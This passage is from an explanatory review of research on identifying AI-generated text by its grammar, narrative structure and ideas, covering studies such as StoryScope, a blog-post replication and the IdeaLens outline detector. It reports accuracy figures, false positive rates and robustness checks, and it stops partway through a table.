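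To check that these habits were choices of wording, Clark and colleagues machine-translated the text into Japanese and back, which should keep the meaning but change the construction. Many of the unusual constructions became rarer. Machine translation tends to replace unusual phrasing with common phrasing whoever wrote the original, which weakens this evidence. However, the same procedure changed text by the small Llama models and the OLMo base model much less, so translation alone probably doesn't explain the result. In the OLMo family, the effect was larger for the assistant than for the base model, and largest for the version trained for reasoning.

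The habits can also weaken from one version to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of these difficult features, and the difference was clear in eight of them. A classifier trained on the grammar of Opus 5 might therefore miss some text by Opus 5.5.

Grammar looks less useful in a direct test of what carries over to new material. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, trained classifiers on 284 features of text from 30 models and ten sources of human writing. The features included grammar, readability and emotion, and three measured lexical richness, meaning how varied a text's vocabulary is. The researchers then tested the classifiers on four new kinds of text, with the AI versions written by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

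| Features used | Macro-F1 on new kinds of text and new models |
|---|---|
| All 284 | 81.1% |
| All except lexical richness | 57.5% |
| Lexical richness alone | 89.4% |

Without the measures of vocabulary, little of what the classifier had learned about grammar helped it on new material. Removing the grammatical features for word forms, such as tense and number, even raised its score by 2.9 points. On familiar sources and models, removing lexical richness lowered the score less, from 83.2 to 68.9 percent.

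This result is limited because most of the 30 training models are old, and each continued a human text from only its first 30 words. Some measures of lexical richness also fall as a text gets longer, so differences in length may explain part of their success. But the result fits what Reinhart and colleagues found when they applied classifiers trained on their own collection to research abstracts by GPT-3.5. Accuracy fell sharply, and the classifiers trained on text from Llama's base models did no better than guessing. Both the genre and the model had changed, so the test can't show which caused the drop.

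### Matching the genre, the prompt and the writer

Genre affects grammar more than whether a person or a model wrote the text. Rallapalli and colleagues counted Biber's features in 467,985 texts by people and 11 older models. A human news report and a machine one were generally more alike than a news report and a poem from the same source. A cutoff for nominalizations that suits fiction could therefore flag many academic papers, whether people or models wrote them. In the same collection, Zanotto and Aroyehun (*Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts*, 2025) found that people wrote simpler sentences than the models and varied more from text to text. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (*ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, 2025) likewise found that ChatGPT adapts to the genre but changes its style less than people do.

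The most closely matched comparison is between a person's draft and a model's edit of the same draft. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) includes this comparison for essays. All three models tested cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 percent. When people edited, the share of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5 percent. The topic and the writer's background can't explain differences between a draft and its edited version, since both are the same essay. However, models may write differently from scratch than when they edit.

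The main studies controlled for different things:

| Study | Genre | What the model received | Human writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinhart and colleagues; Milička and colleagues | Matched | The opening of the human text | The author of that opening |
| *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* | Matched | The person's own draft | The author of that draft |
| Clark and colleagues (essays only) | Matched | The students' assignment | Students with high marks |
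| Gude and colleagues | News only | The headline and first three words | *New York Times* journalists |
| Nieth and colleagues | Matched | A description of the topic or setting | Not individually matched |
| Rallapalli and colleagues | Matched | The title | Not individually matched |

The differences remain in the first two rows, so genre and topic can't fully explain them. The prompt is harder to rule out. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long set of instructions that ChatGPT used, its style became closer to GPT-4's than to its own style under a short instruction.

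Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, isolated the effect of writing instructions in Russian text. Four models each completed the same 45 writing tasks under different instructions, ranging from a neutral specification to a request to avoid typical features of machine text. Four scoring methods then rated how machine-like the texts were. Changing only the instructions moved three of the scores in one direction and the fourth in the other. Kirichenko also reviewed 73 earlier studies and found none that had measured the effect of writing conditions separately from the effect of who or what wrote the text.

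The choice of human writers matters for the same reason. Professional journalists, students and people writing in a second language differ in grammar, so a model may look unusual beside one group and ordinary beside another. Kirichenko cites work by Fredrick and Craven in which changing the human comparison group reversed the difference in lexical diversity. This is a reason for caution about measures of this kind, which carried over best for El Attar and colleagues.

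The human and machine texts in a collection can also differ for reasons unrelated to how they were written. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026), counts of line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and em dashes were enough to separate human from machine text in three collections, with an AUROC of at least 0.943. Some of these differences came from how researchers had gathered and stored the files. A classifier given both grammar and formatting could therefore score highly on such a collection without relying on grammar.

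Even a well-matched comparison of grammar may partly measure content. Gude and colleagues found that *New York Times* journalists used more proper names and phrases of measurement, such as "a few years," than recent models did. The models more often ended sentences with added phrases such as "killing all on board." The researchers attribute much of the models' narrower grammar to missing names, dates and quantities, which the models perhaps leave out to avoid factual errors. A parser counts these omissions as fewer noun phrases of certain kinds, but they are also missing facts that a reporter would include.

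## Can machine text be identified from discourse features alone?

Discourse features directly measure choices of content, such as leaving out names and dates, and choices of arrangement. In matched collections, these features can separate most machine text from human text. In two studies from 2026, classifiers reached macro-F1 scores of 93.2 percent on short stories and 97.0 percent on company blog posts without using the texts' wording.

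Despite those scores, the first classifier mislabeled about 11 percent of human stories as AI-generated, and the second mislabeled 6.9 percent of human posts. The best detectors that use the full text mislabel at most about one in a thousand human-written English texts.

### Earlier work on discourse

Researchers began measuring discourse in machine text some years earlier. *Threads of Subtlety* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used parse trees of whole documents to look for discourse motifs, small patterns in how the parts of a text relate to one another. As *Under the Surface* (2024) explains, a parser labels the relations between passages, such as one giving background to another or evaluating it, and software then counts the small combinations that recur. In Yelp reviews, people used more temporal and evaluative relations ("we waited an hour, and the soup was dull"), while models gave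 more background about the place. *Detecting Machine-Generated Long-Form Content with Latent-Space Variables* (Tian, Pan and Peng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 also differ from people in how they select events and move between them.

Namuduri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *QUDsim*, treated a text as a series of answers to unstated questions. A story about a canceled ferry and a story about a closed school share no events, but both may answer "What did the community lose?" and then "Why did it end?" GPT-4o divided each text into segments, removed names and details, and wrote one or two such questions for each segment. It then looked for sentences in a second text that answered them. For segment *i* of text S and segment *j* of text T,

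similarity(Sᵢ → Tⱼ) = average, over the questions from Sᵢ, of (answering sentences in Tⱼ / answering sentences in all of T).

Suppose a segment yields two questions. In text T, four sentences answer the first question, and three of them are in segment *j*. Two sentences answer the second, and one of them is in segment *j*. The similarity is the average of these fractions, (3/4 + 1/2) / 2, or 0.625. The method repeats the calculation in the other direction and takes the harmonic mean of the two results, so two segments match only if each answers the other's questions.

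By this measure, texts by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash resembled one another more than they resembled human texts. Pairs of texts by different models averaged 0.8 to 1.2 instances of two matching segments in a row, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for pairs of one AI text and one human text. But the study had only 90 AI texts and 10 human ones. Finding the answers also takes judgment, and the sentences picked by two trained annotators overlapped by only 45 percent on average. The study is good evidence that models of that generation reused their outlines, but it did not test a detector.

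### How StoryScope works

Russell and colleagues tested detection on a much larger scale. They took 10,272 short stories from Books3, a dataset of published books, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash infer a writing prompt from each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote stories from those prompts. Including the originals, the dataset had 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words.

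The researchers did not decide in advance which narrative choices to measure. They set aside 600 stories, the six versions for each of 100 prompts, and used GPT-5.1 to look for differences in three steps:

1. **Templates.** GPT-5.1 converted each story into an outline with fields for its characters, their motives, the causes of events, the setting, the order of telling and so on. The fields came from NarraBench, an existing taxonomy of narrative.
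2. **Comparison.** It compared the six outlines for each prompt, with the names of the sources hidden, and noted where they diverged.
3. **Feature discovery.** It turned these notes into questions with fixed answers. Three runs produced 408 questions, and merging near-duplicates left 304.

One question is how often the narrative jumps across time, rated from 1 to 5. Another is whether the protagonist's choices or external events resolve the plot.

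The templates strongly affect which questions emerge. In an early trial without them, GPT-5.1 proposed mostly stylistic features, such as humor and vocabulary, and only 6 of the 20 most useful features matched those from the version with templates. The final list is therefore one possible description of how the stories differ.

Gemini 3 Flash then read every story in full and answered all 304 questions. Russell and colleagues set aside 47 questions about style, which left 257 narrative features. They trained XGBoost on the answers, a program that adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. The test set contained 8,301 stories from 1,384 prompts not used in training.

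| What the classifier received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Story length only | 55.9% |
| 30 core narrative features | 84.8% |
| 39 style features | 85.8% |
| 257 narrative features | 93.2% |
| All 304 features | 96.0% |
| Frequencies of words and word pairs | 99.7% |
| The text itself (ModernBERT, a trained classifier) | 99.9% |

The narrative features outperformed the style features by 7.4 points, but the style features capture only a small part of a story's wording. Like the narrative features, all 39 are answers to questions, such as how dense the figurative language is. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs made almost no errors, so the gap doesn't show that plot identifies AI fiction better than wording does. The narrative features are interesting because they can identify AI fiction without relying on its wording.

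The classifier had a false positive rate of about 11 percent, meaning it labeled that share of human stories as AI-generated, and it missed about 2 percent of AI stories. These rates can be calculated from two other figures in the paper, an F1 of 88.6 percent on human stories and a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of human and AI stories judged correctly) of 93.2 percent. With 1,384 human and 6,917 AI stories in the test, those figures imply that the classifier judged about 88.7 percent of the human stories and 97.7 percent of the AI stories correctly. It made roughly 160 errors on each group, but the false positive rate is higher than the miss rate because the test had five times as many AI stories as human ones.

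### What sets the stories apart

The researchers found thirty features that separated human stories from those of all five models and remained important when they retrained the classifier on resampled data. The table shows the ones with the clearest rates.

| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Characters' emotions appear mainly as physical sensations | 38% | 81% |
| Smell is among the most prominent senses | 57% | 82% |
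| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Characters use dialogue for philosophical debate | 34% | 59% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The story refers to other works or authors by name | 47% | 24% |
| The protagonist's choices are morally ambiguous | 59% | 38% |
| The story mainly names emotions directly | 29% | 8% |

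A model tends to describe a tightening chest and cold sweat where a person might write that a character felt afraid. AI stories also explain their themes more openly and follow a single chain of events. Human stories jump in time somewhat more, averaging 2.40 on the five-point scale against 2.12 for AI stories, and are more likely to contain a surprise that changes the meaning of earlier scenes.

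No single feature would make a usable detector. A rule that flagged every story with bodily emotions would catch 81 percent of the AI stories but wrongly flag 38 percent of the human ones. Combining features helps because weak evidence accumulates. Bodily emotion is 2.1 times as common in AI stories as in human ones, prominent smells are 1.4 times as common, and a narrator who comments on the theme is 1.5 times as common. If these features were independent, all three would appear together about 4.5 times as often in AI stories as in human ones.

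In practice the discourse features overlap, since a story that explains its theme is also likely to include a philosophical conversation. When the researchers retrained the classifier nine times, each time leaving out one group of features, such as those about characters or setting, macro-F1 never fell by more than 1.2 points. An author who changed only the setting or only the characters would therefore probably still be detected from the remaining features.

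The features also help identify which model wrote a story. A version of the classifier that chose among the human author and the five models was right 68.4 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. Events escalated less in Claude's stories than in those from any other source, and 64 percent of GPT's stories used gossip as a plot device, compared with 44 to 55 percent for the other sources. The models were still more like one another than like the human authors, and most of the classifier's mistakes confused one model with another, especially among DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi.

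### How unusual are human stories?

Russell and colleagues also measured how rare each story's combination of choices was. They represented every story as a point whose coordinates are its answers to the narrative questions, rescaled so that no question dominates merely because of its units. A story's rarity is its average distance to its 25 nearest neighbors,

rarity = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₅) / 25,

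where each *d* is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. A story that makes the same choices as many others lies in a crowded region and scores low. The researchers converted the result to a percentile.

Human stories had an average rarity percentile of 0.71, compared with 0.49 for AI stories. Each prompt had one human story and five AI stories, and the human story was the rarest of the six for 57.8 percent of prompts, compared with 16.7 percent expected by chance. But the two groups overlap heavily. The rarest 1 percent of test stories included 42 by people and 41 by models, so a very unusual plot is poor evidence that a person wrote the story. Because there were five times as many AI stories, a human story was still about five times as likely as an AI story to be in the rarest 1 percent.

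The makeup of the collection favors this result. Five of every six stories are AI-generated, and AI stories resemble one another, so an AI story will usually have many close neighbors. The gap might be smaller in a collection with five human stories for every AI one. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing each source only with itself. Human stories were 22 percent farther from the average human story than a model's stories were from that model's average. This supports the view that human fiction is more varied, although the measure compares many authors with one model at a time.

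The researchers use rarity as a proxy for originality. This is a reasonable statistical measure, but it doesn't indicate quality, since a confused plot can be as rare as an inventive one.

### Editing the style of AI stories

If the narrative features measure something other than prose, improving the prose should not affect them much. Russell and colleagues tested this by having Gemini edit 278 of its own stories. It used a method that Chakrabarty and colleagues developed with professional writers, which finds and rewrites seven kinds of flaw, including clichés, purple prose and redundant exposition. After the edits, macro-F1 fell from 95.5 to 93.9 percent.

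The small drop shows that the classifier does not depend on those flaws. It gives little information about more ambitious revisions, because the edits were meant to improve passages, not to add a subplot or remove the narrator's moral. The test also covered only one model, which both wrote and edited the text.

### The same design on company blog posts

Fiction gives an author many choices that a practical article does not. In September 2026 Madler repeated the design on 2,250 blog posts from 268 companies that sell to other businesses. The posts came from web archive snapshots made between 2008 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so chatbots can't have written them. The same five models each wrote a mirror text of every post from an inferred brief, which brought the total to 13,500 posts.

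Since blog posts have no plot, Madler had a model study a sample of human posts and derive new categories, such as purpose, evidence, voices, and structure and flow. The final list has 203 questions, 27 about style and 176 about structure. Madler also made the test stricter by keeping all posts from a company in the same part of the data, so that a classifier couldn't do well by recognizing a company's habits from training.

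The 176 structural features gave a macro-F1 of 97.0 percent. The typical AI post states its thesis before the first section, announces what will follow, contrasts its subject with an older way of working and closes with a summary, all in a confident institutional voice. An invented example might begin, "Structured onboarding saves time. In this post, we'll cover why the old approach fails and three ways to fix it," and end, "In short, structured onboarding saves time." Human posts were less likely to follow this plan.

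The difference in rarity was also much larger than in fiction. About 47 percent of human posts were among the rarest tenth of the collection, compared with 3 percent of AI posts. The rarest 1 percent contained 146 human posts and two AI posts. Madler points out that the features were tailored to this collection and these sources, which probably enlarges the effect, so the result does not establish that AI text is easier to detect in blog posts than in stories.

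#### The errors behind the headline

The test set held 290 human posts and 1,450 AI posts. The structural classifier made 29 errors. It labeled 20 human posts (6.9 percent) as AI-generated and nine AI posts as human. These counts reproduce the headline F1 of 97.0 percent, which is the average of 94.9 percent for human posts and 99.0 percent for AI posts.

The test posts come from only 38 companies, so a few unusual house styles could change the false positive rate considerably. Even if all 290 posts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 4.5 and 10 percent.

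#### Rewording every AI post

Madler's rewording test is broader than the one on stories. Each of the five models rewrote all its own posts in the test set, with instructions to remove typical flaws of AI prose while keeping every claim, fact and link. In a separate check, 98.2 percent of the final versions preserved all the original claims. On average, 73 percent of the 13-word sequences in a post no longer appeared in its final version.

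After the rewording, macro-F1 was 96.1 percent, and 18 of the 1,450 AI posts (1.2 percent) passed as human, up from 9. The false positive rate stayed at 6.9 percent because Madler did not reword the human posts.

The models differed greatly in how much they reworded. Claude kept 53.5 percent of its original 13-word sequences and Gemini kept only 0.3 percent, yet macro-F1 was slightly higher for Gemini's reworded posts (95.9 percent) than for Claude's (95.3 percent). If the structural features had depended on exact phrases, replacing nearly all of them should have visibly changed the score. This is the best evidence in either study that the classifier does not need the original wording.

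The instruction to preserve every claim also limits the test. Someone trying to hide their use of AI could delete the closing summary, move the thesis or replace a general claim with a story about a customer. Madler tested neither such edits nor the commercial tools that promise to make AI text seem human.

### How far can the comparison be trusted?

Both studies compare texts on the same subject, so a classifier can't succeed by learning differences in topic. But the design has weaknesses, most of which concern what the human and AI authors had to work with.

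#### Prompts inferred from finished texts

The prompts in Russell and colleagues' study were limited to 120 words and had to convey the original story's "essence / theme / style." One prompt calls for a story in which a bone expert is drawn into a police investigation and the experience challenges her academic detachment, "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead." The original author never received such an instruction. When a model's narrator explains how the character has changed, the model may partly be following the prompt, which could inflate the difference between human and AI stories in how openly they state their themes.

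The brief can also leave out details that the human author had. Madler acknowledges that a company's writers knew their business, while the model saw only a summary, so some differences may come from what the brief omitted rather than from how models write. For example, a writer who has just spoken to a customer can quote them, but a model with only a brief has to invent a quotation or do without one. A model given full notes might produce a post with a more human profile.

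Inferred prompts can also make AI text look more human, because the premise, the main character and often the conflict come from a published author. A model choosing for itself might well write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, as the models in Hamilton and Mimno's study often did. The two effects work in opposite directions, and neither study measures their relative size.

#### First drafts against published work

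Every AI text in the main tests is a model's first attempt. Nobody asked for a second draft, suggested a less obvious ending or combined the best parts of several versions. The human stories had been published in books, so most had probably been edited. Some of the differences between the human and AI texts could therefore come from revision.

The false positive rate of 11 percent applies to published fiction, and the rate of 6.9 percent to company blogs. Neither study includes students, amateurs or people writing in a second language. Teachers often tell students to state a thesis early and return to it in the conclusion, and both features point toward AI in blog posts. Essays that follow this advice may therefore be flagged more often than company posts.

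The human and AI posts in the blog study also differ in date. The human posts all predate ChatGPT, and the AI posts are all from August 2026. Madler tried to predict when a human post was published from its structural features and did no better than chance, so a general change in writing over time is unlikely to explain the structural differences between the two groups. But because those human posts all predate ChatGPT, the check can't show whether people have since begun to write more like the models. If they have, the false positive rate would be higher today.

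#### Models as annotators

A language model answers all the questions, so the results depend on how well it reads. Russell and colleagues had two people answer 20 questions about each of 12 stories. Agreement between the people and the model averaged 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the two people was 0.74. The model gave largely the same answers when it scored stories five times.

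Although the classifier is never given the prose, wording could still influence the features, because the annotating model reads the full story or post. That model may be more likely to report a heavy moral or a tidy plot when the text sounds machine-written. Its agreement with two human readers makes a large bias of this kind less likely, but the check covers only 12 stories.

The rewording tests do not fully exclude it either, since the model that wrote each text also reworded it, and the result was still machine prose. In a stronger test, skilled people would rewrite AI texts in their own words while keeping the plot or argument, and models would do the same with human texts. If the features measure only ideas, the verdicts should stay the same.

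#### Length, topic and memory

Both studies checked whether a simpler difference could explain their results. For example, human stories were longer than AI stories on average, and a model might reproduce parts of a famous story from its training data. The table shows how macro-F1 changed, or how much it varied, in each check.

| Check | Short stories | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 93.2% | 97.0% |
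| Human and AI test texts matched for length | 93.2% | 96.9% |
| Prompts with suspected memorization removed | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| Range across topics or industries | 90.0% to 96.2% | 94.8% to 100% |

Length and copied text do not account for the results. The differences between topics and between industries were not statistically significant, although some groups were small. The memorization checks detect only shared sequences of words, so they would miss a memorized plot retold in new words. Such a retelling would make the model's story more like the human one, so it would be more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

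#### Formatting and titles

The human blog posts came from archived web pages and the AI posts came directly from the models, so the two sets could differ in ways unrelated to the writing. Madler rescored posts after changing their formatting and removed 11 features whose answers shifted too much. The classifier still caught 249 of 250 AI posts after the Markdown formatting was removed, and 247 after the titles were removed as well.

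A difference in how posts were prepared can easily be mistaken for a sign of AI writing. An earlier version of the paper listed promising a payoff in the title among the strongest signs, with a gap of 62 percentage points between AI and human posts, but the human posts had been scored without their titles. The latest version, which adds the formatting filter, no longer includes this habit in its description of a typical AI post. When Madler added titles to 235 human posts, the number wrongly called AI fell from 18 to 15, so missing titles may have caused a few of the false positives.

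The human and machine posts in the blog collection also differ in format. Some human posts are interviews, transcripts or roundups of links, which the models almost never produced from their briefs. Classifying an interview as human is correct in this collection, but the format would be weak evidence of authorship elsewhere, since anyone can ask a model to write an interview.

#### Independence of the two studies

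The blog study is not a fully independent replication, because it uses the same five models, the same kind of mirror text and an adapted version of the same code. A flaw in the shared design could affect both results in the same way.

Madler also found five defects in the code that Russell and colleagues had released. In the comparison stage, the prompt called for a comparison of two templates, whereas the paper describes comparing all six. Another defect was that the code did not convert the answers into numbers, although the paper says it did. After correcting the code to match the published method, Madler reproduced the main findings. This supports the general result but leaves some doubt about exactly which procedure produced the original numbers.

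Madler runs Sitefire, a company that helps businesses appear in the answers of AI search engines, and both people who checked the model's annotations are affiliated with the company. The questions, prompts and code are public, but researchers must request the model's annotations of individual posts. Having outsiders repeat the check would be valuable because the whole method depends on those annotations.

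### Arrangement, substance or prose?

The features that the two papers call narrative and structural belong to several of the four layers. Time jumps in a story and the position of a thesis in a blog post are arrangement. References to named authors and descriptions of smells are substance. A subplot is mainly substance because it adds events, but it also changes how the story is organized.

Some discourse features are close to prose style. The largest gap in the table of story features is in how characters' emotions appear. "She was afraid" and "her chest tightened" may describe the same moment, and an editor could swap them without changing what happens. Russell and colleagues count this as a feature of character, not style. They also count the density of sensory description as narrative, under a rule that excludes only features that concern the texture of the prose. Other researchers could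 reasonably draw the line elsewhere. The confident institutional voice in the blog study is a similar case.

The researchers also trained a separate classifier on each group of narrative features to get a rough idea of which ones best distinguish machine-written fiction from human fiction.

| Group of features used alone | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Characters | 80.2% |
| Situatedness (themes, references to other works, address to the reader) | 77.3% |
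| Plot | 74.5% |
| Perspective | 71.3% |
| Setting | 70.6% |
| Social networks | 67.9% |
| Events | 67.8% |
| Revelation (when the reader learns things) | 67.2% |
| Temporal structure | 62.0% |

Revelation and temporal structure, the groups closest to pure arrangement, did worst. Temporal structure alone scored only about six points higher than story length. Removing it from the full set lowered the score by 0.2 points, and removing revelation raised it by 0.3. Human authors use more flashbacks, but the classifier does almost as well without that information. The ranking is approximate because the groups contain different numbers of questions, and "characters" includes the feature about bodily emotion, which borders on prose style. Even so, most of the evidence in fiction seems to come from what the stories contain and how they present it, not from the order in which it appears.

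Arrangement probably matters more in blog posts. Madler's description of a typical AI post lists five traits, and three of them (an early thesis, an announced outline and a closing summary) concern which parts the post has and where they appear. The difference may be due to genre, since a short practical article has fewer events and characters to reveal its author. But the two studies also had different research questions, and neither reordered a text's claims while keeping the claims the same, so their scores can't show how well a detector would do with arrangement alone.

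## Does the signal lie in how a text is arranged or in what it says?

The signal lies mostly in what a text says. The best evidence comes from IdeaLens, a detector that Rajendhran and colleagues released in October 2026. It reads only an outline of a document. It identified AI texts almost as well when the researchers shuffled the outline or removed the labels describing what each part does. People and models also arrange texts differently, but arrangement adds little for a detector that already has the content.

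### Turning a document into an outline

An outline here is an ordered list of items. Each item pairs a discourse role, which is the job a passage does in the text, with a short description of its content. For the invented paragraph about the island ferry, the outline might look like this:

| Role | Content |
|---|---|
| Event Account | Ferry service to the island ended in March. |
| Explanation | The engine had failed, and local government declined to pay for another. |
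| Event Account | Two households left for the mainland. |
| Illustration | The writer's aunt got herself a rowing boat. |

The roles and their order record the arrangement, and the descriptions record the substance.

Rajendhran and colleagues used language models to build the outlines. GPT-5.6 Sol first drew up a set of roles for each of eight formats, such as news articles, user reviews and creative writing. Nonfiction has 42 roles, including "Evidence," "Rebuttal" and "Recommendation." Two Gemini models then wrote an outline of each document. Finally, Gemini 3.1 Pro paraphrased each outline without seeing the document, to remove wording carried over from it. The paraphrased outlines shared less than 1 percent of their five-word sequences with the documents.

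The collection contains about one million English web pages of at least 500 words. Nobody knows whether a person or an AI came up with each page's ideas, so the researchers used labels from Pangram 3.3.2, which classifies prose. They kept only pages that Pangram had labeled entirely human or entirely AI, assuming that a page's ideas and words usually have the same source. They then trained a language model to predict the label from the paraphrased outline.

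ProseLens, the control, has the same base model, training documents and labels as IdeaLens but is given the full text instead of an outline, so any difference in their behavior should come from the outlines. On texts whose ideas and words had the same source, IdeaLens detected an average of 91.1 percent of AI texts, with a false positive rate of 0.6 percent. ProseLens detected 98.9 percent, with a rate of 0.7 percent. Wording improved detection, but most of the AI texts were recognizable without it.

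Some of the original wording could have survived in the outlines. On the paraphrased outlines of 1,000 documents, Pangram 4 reached an AUROC of 0.733, well above chance, while IdeaLens reached 0.995. Pangram may have detected leftover phrasing, or it may respond to content as well as prose. A second check suggests leftover phrasing matters little to IdeaLens. When the researchers paraphrased about 2,500 documents sentence by sentence before extracting the outlines, 98.6 percent of its verdicts stayed the same.

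### Taking the outline apart

Rajendhran and colleagues investigated which part of the outline IdeaLens uses by changing the outlines of 2,500 test documents and resetting the threshold for each version.

| What IdeaLens received | AUROC | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full outline | 0.995 | 94.7% | 2.2% |
| Content without role labels | 0.993 | 93.2% | 2.3% |
| Items in random order | 0.993 | 90.5% | 1.9% |
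| Items scored one at a time, then combined | 0.972 | 60.1% | 1.2% |
| Role labels without content | 0.601 | 2.4% | 0.4% |

These figures measure agreement with Pangram's labels, because nobody knows for certain who wrote the pages. Removing the role labels or shuffling the items hardly changed the AUROC, although shuffling lowered the detection rate by about four points. Without the content, IdeaLens did little better than guessing. It also caught far fewer AI texts when it scored each item separately, so it seems to rely on how the items fit together, though their order matters little.

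IdeaLens had learned from outlines that included content, and the researchers removed the content only at test time. The 0.601 therefore shows what IdeaLens relies on. A detector trained to use arrangement might get much more information about authorship from it.

The researchers also trained a smaller model, ModernBERT, on the role labels alone. It reached an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.990 for the same kind of model with full outlines. The gap is wider at a low false positive rate, where the roles-only model caught 39.0 percent of AI texts and the full-outline model caught 87.5 percent. People and models therefore arrange texts differently, but the difference is too weak for a good detector and mostly duplicates information already in the content. Even the 0.913 may not reflect order, because a list of roles also shows which roles a text contains and roughly how many points it makes.

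Role labels probably understate how much of the signal lies in arrangement, because they describe it only coarsely. If an essay states its thesis at the start and repeats it at the end, both passages might be labeled "Claim," with nothing to show that they make the same claim. Two "Event Accounts" in a row get the same labels whether they are in chronological order or one is a flashback. The labels are also noisy. In a trial on 198 documents, the two Gemini models chose the same role as Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, for only about 65 percent of the matched items.

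The content descriptions can also contain information about arrangement. In the outline of Stanley Druckenmiller's op-ed, one description begins by identifying the passage as the conclusion. Shuffling the items or deleting the role labels would not hide this. The result of 0.993 for content without roles therefore doesn't measure substance alone.

### When a model writes from a person's plan

In the rewording tests on stories and blog posts, each model reworked only its own text. Rajendhran and colleagues had models and people write up each other's ideas.

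The IdeaShift test used 237 web pages labeled as human-written. GPT-5.6 models wrote new documents from prompts that revealed more and more of each original page. Because a model wrote every word, a detector that responds to prose should flag all the new documents, but one that responds to ideas should flag fewer as the prompts reveal more of the person's plan.

| What the prompt contained | Flagged by IdeaLens | Flagged by Pangram 4 |
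|---|---|---|
| Document type and topic | 94.9% | 100% |
| Also genre, audience and tone | 91.1% | 100% |
| Also the main themes | 86.1% | 100% |
| Also the order of the roles | 78.9% | 99.6% |
| Themes and full outline | 23.6% | 98.3% |
| Full outline, with an instruction to add nothing | 6.8% | 92.4% |

Giving the model the order of the roles lowered the share of documents IdeaLens flagged by 7 percentage points, and adding the content lowered it by another 55. This fits the ablation, but it is not independent evidence about arrangement, because a detector that makes little use of roles will hardly react when a model copies a person's roles. The themes row is more informative, because documents written from a person's themes already covered much of the same material as the originals, yet IdeaLens still flagged 86 percent of them. The verdicts changed only when the model also received the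 particular points and details.

A longer prompt does not by itself make IdeaLens classify a text as human. The researchers ran the same procedure on 263 pages labeled AI, and IdeaLens flagged at least 96.6 percent of the new documents as AI, no matter how much of the plan the prompt contained.

The test favors IdeaLens because the most detailed prompts contain the same kind of outline that it reads. A student's real notes would be less complete, and the model would fill the gaps with its own ideas. But IdeaLens also did well on human work that other researchers had models polish, translate or rewrite. Across 12 evaluations of human ideas in AI prose, including IdeaShift, it labeled an average of 94.7 percent of the texts human, compared with 50.7 percent for ProseLens and 43.8 percent for Pangram 4. The two prose detectors are correct when they flag these texts, since a model did change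 the words.

### When people write from a model's plan

In the reverse case, called TwiceTold, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 50 short stories, and the researchers extracted an outline of each. Seventeen computer science students and faculty members then wrote their own versions from the outlines, in person and without seeing the model's stories. The results are the clearest sign that a model's ideas can remain recognizable in a person's words.

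| Detector | AI originals flagged | Human-written versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| IdeaLens | 48 of 50 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Pangram 4 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| ProseLens | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

With so few stories, the true rate for IdeaLens could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 79 percent. Some of its 16 misses are also debatable, because the stories contain human ideas too. The writers kept about 94 percent of the outlines' points, but about 20 percent of the points in their stories were new. Most of the missed stories had fantasy or speculative elements, and their writers had generally added events or details of the imagined world.

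Part of the signal comes from names. The model's outlines often used names such as "Mara" and a town called "Bellweather," and the writers had to keep them. When Rajendhran and colleagues replaced the names of people and places with common American ones, IdeaLens's average probability of AI for the stories fell from 79.8 to 69.4 percent, so most of the signal remained. Names are hard to assign to one layer, because a character's name is both a detail the author chose and a word a detector can look up.

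The result also depends on how much detail the outline keeps. When the researchers gave IdeaLens the full stories instead of outlines, it flagged only three of the 50. They suspect that the full text revealed the many small details people had added, which make IdeaLens more likely to classify ideas as human. The model that writes the outline therefore partly determines what counts as a text's ideas and what counts as its prose.

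### The same test in 24 languages

If IdeaLens responds to content, it should work in languages it was not trained on, as long as a model can outline the text in English. The researchers tested this on 10,160 human web pages from before 2022, in 24 languages including Spanish and Yoruba. For each page, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote two texts in the same language, one from the topic alone and one from the page's full outline.

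| Detector | Human pages flagged | AI text from a topic flagged | AI text from a person's outline flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdeaLens | 0.1% | 95.3% | 0.7% |
| ProseLens | 0.0% | 82.5% | 44.5% |
| Pangram 4 | 0.0% | 85.4% | 61.9% |

The difference was largest in languages with little text online. In Amharic, IdeaLens caught 96 percent of the texts written from a topic, and Pangram 4 caught none. English phrasing can't explain this result. But a single model wrote all the AI texts and also extracted the outlines for IdeaLens, so the test covers only one model's ideas, though in many languages.

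### What makes an idea look machine-made

To describe what IdeaLens had learned, Rajendhran and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol thousands of outline items that IdeaLens had scored as very human or very AI-like and asked it to propose differences between the two groups. They merged duplicates, which left 79 features, and summarized these as four contrasts.

| Contrast | Idea from a human text | Idea from an AI text |
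|---|---|---|
| Details that matter to the point, or that would fit any similar subject | A camera's battery and memory-card hatch can't open while the camera is on a tripod. | A speaker has "premium audio fidelity" and simple controls. |
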